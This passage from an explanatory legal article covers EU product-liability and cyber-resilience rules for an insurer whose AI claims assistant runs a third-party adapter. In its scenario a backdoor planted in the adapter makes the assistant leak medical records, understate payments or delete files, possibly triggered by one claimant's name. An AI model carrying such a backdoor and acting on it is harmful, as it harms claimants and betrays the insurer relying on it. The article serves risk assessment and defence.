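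On the other hand, weights determine what a program does and have no purpose outside one. A court could decide that treating them as mere data would leave out the most important part of an AI product. A repository that includes Python code clearly contains software, whatever the status of its weights.

The insurer would gain little by arguing that weights aren't software, because it must assess the security risks of its app as a whole. Whether weights are software matters more to someone who sells adapters as separate products. If an adapter is software and works with a connected device or network, its seller could have a manufacturer's duties.

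Authors who give software away usually don't have those duties. Free and open-source software falls under the Act only when someone supplies it commercially, for example by charging for it or demanding users' personal data for unrelated purposes. The definition requires openly shared source code, and it's unclear how that applies to an adapter. For example, PlainClaims might publish the weights but not the letters or the program that produced them.

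The Commission may also issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### Compensation for a defective product

The European Union's revised product-liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products first supplied after 8 December 2026, so an app released earlier falls under the older rules. Each member country must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. About a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

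The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online, so moving the assistant from an app to a website wouldn't change whether it is covered. But it provides compensation for only some kinds of harm, and data leaks aren't among them.

| Harm caused by the assistant | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| It emails a claimant's medical records to a stranger | Not by itself |
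| The leak causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| It understates a flood payment | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It deletes a claimant's family photographs | Yes, for losses such as the cost of recovering them |
| It deletes a shop owner's business accounts | No, because the data is for professional use |

The claimant could still use the GDPR for the leak, and contract law for the missing flood money.

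If the harm is covered, the insurer can't reduce what it owes the claimant by blaming the criminal who planted the backdoor. A warning in the app that answers may be unsafe wouldn't protect the insurer either. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the insurer to hand over evidence. When technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it's likely. The insurer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

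The insurer's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This argument has some merit, because no existing test can prove that an adapter has no hidden defects. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the insurer knew. If a test with ten fake medical records would have exposed the leak, the defence should fail. The insurer would have a much stronger case if the defect were a backdoor triggered by a single claimant's name.

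A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence doesn't cover defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control, including updates it authorises someone else to supply. An insurer whose servers automatically fetch the latest adapter has arguably authorised whatever PlainClaims uploads next. Pinning the adapter to a tested version would remove that problem.

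### The hub and the adapter's author

A hub has few duties under EU product laws for the files that its users upload. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it to the market under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's product-liability directive treats free and open-source software similarly. A hub that sold adapters itself would have more duties. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can also become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't act quickly.

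The author of a free adapter is also hard to hold liable for an accidental defect. If PlainClaims published the adapter as open-source software, and not as part of a business, the product-liability directive doesn't apply to the adapter. When a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer instead. If PlainClaims sold the adapter, it could be liable alongside the insurer as the maker of a defective component, provided a court treats weights as software.

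Common open-source licences do not help the insurer. Under both MIT and Apache 2.0, the work comes "as is", without a warranty, although Apache's limit on liability has an exception where the law requires one, for example for deliberate acts. The claimant never agreed to the licence, and under the directive no contract can remove an injured person's right to compensation. The disclaimer mainly makes it harder for the insurer to recover its own losses from PlainClaims.

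### What a contract can add

An insurer that buys an adapter or pays for fine-tuning can negotiate better terms than those of a free licence. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to check that their supplier contracts give them the information and support they need to deal with vulnerabilities. For an adapter, the contract could require the supplier to name the base model and the training data, deliver a file with a fixed digest, report any poisoning discovered later, and pay for losses the poisoning causes.

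The last promise is worth only as much as the supplier can pay. If a three-person company sold the adapter for €2,000 and the leak cost the insurer €5 million, the insurer would probably bear most of the cost even if it won in court. Small software suppliers can also ask their customers to waive the right to recover product-liability payments from them, and the directive makes the waiver binding. An insurer that signs one should budget for the whole loss.
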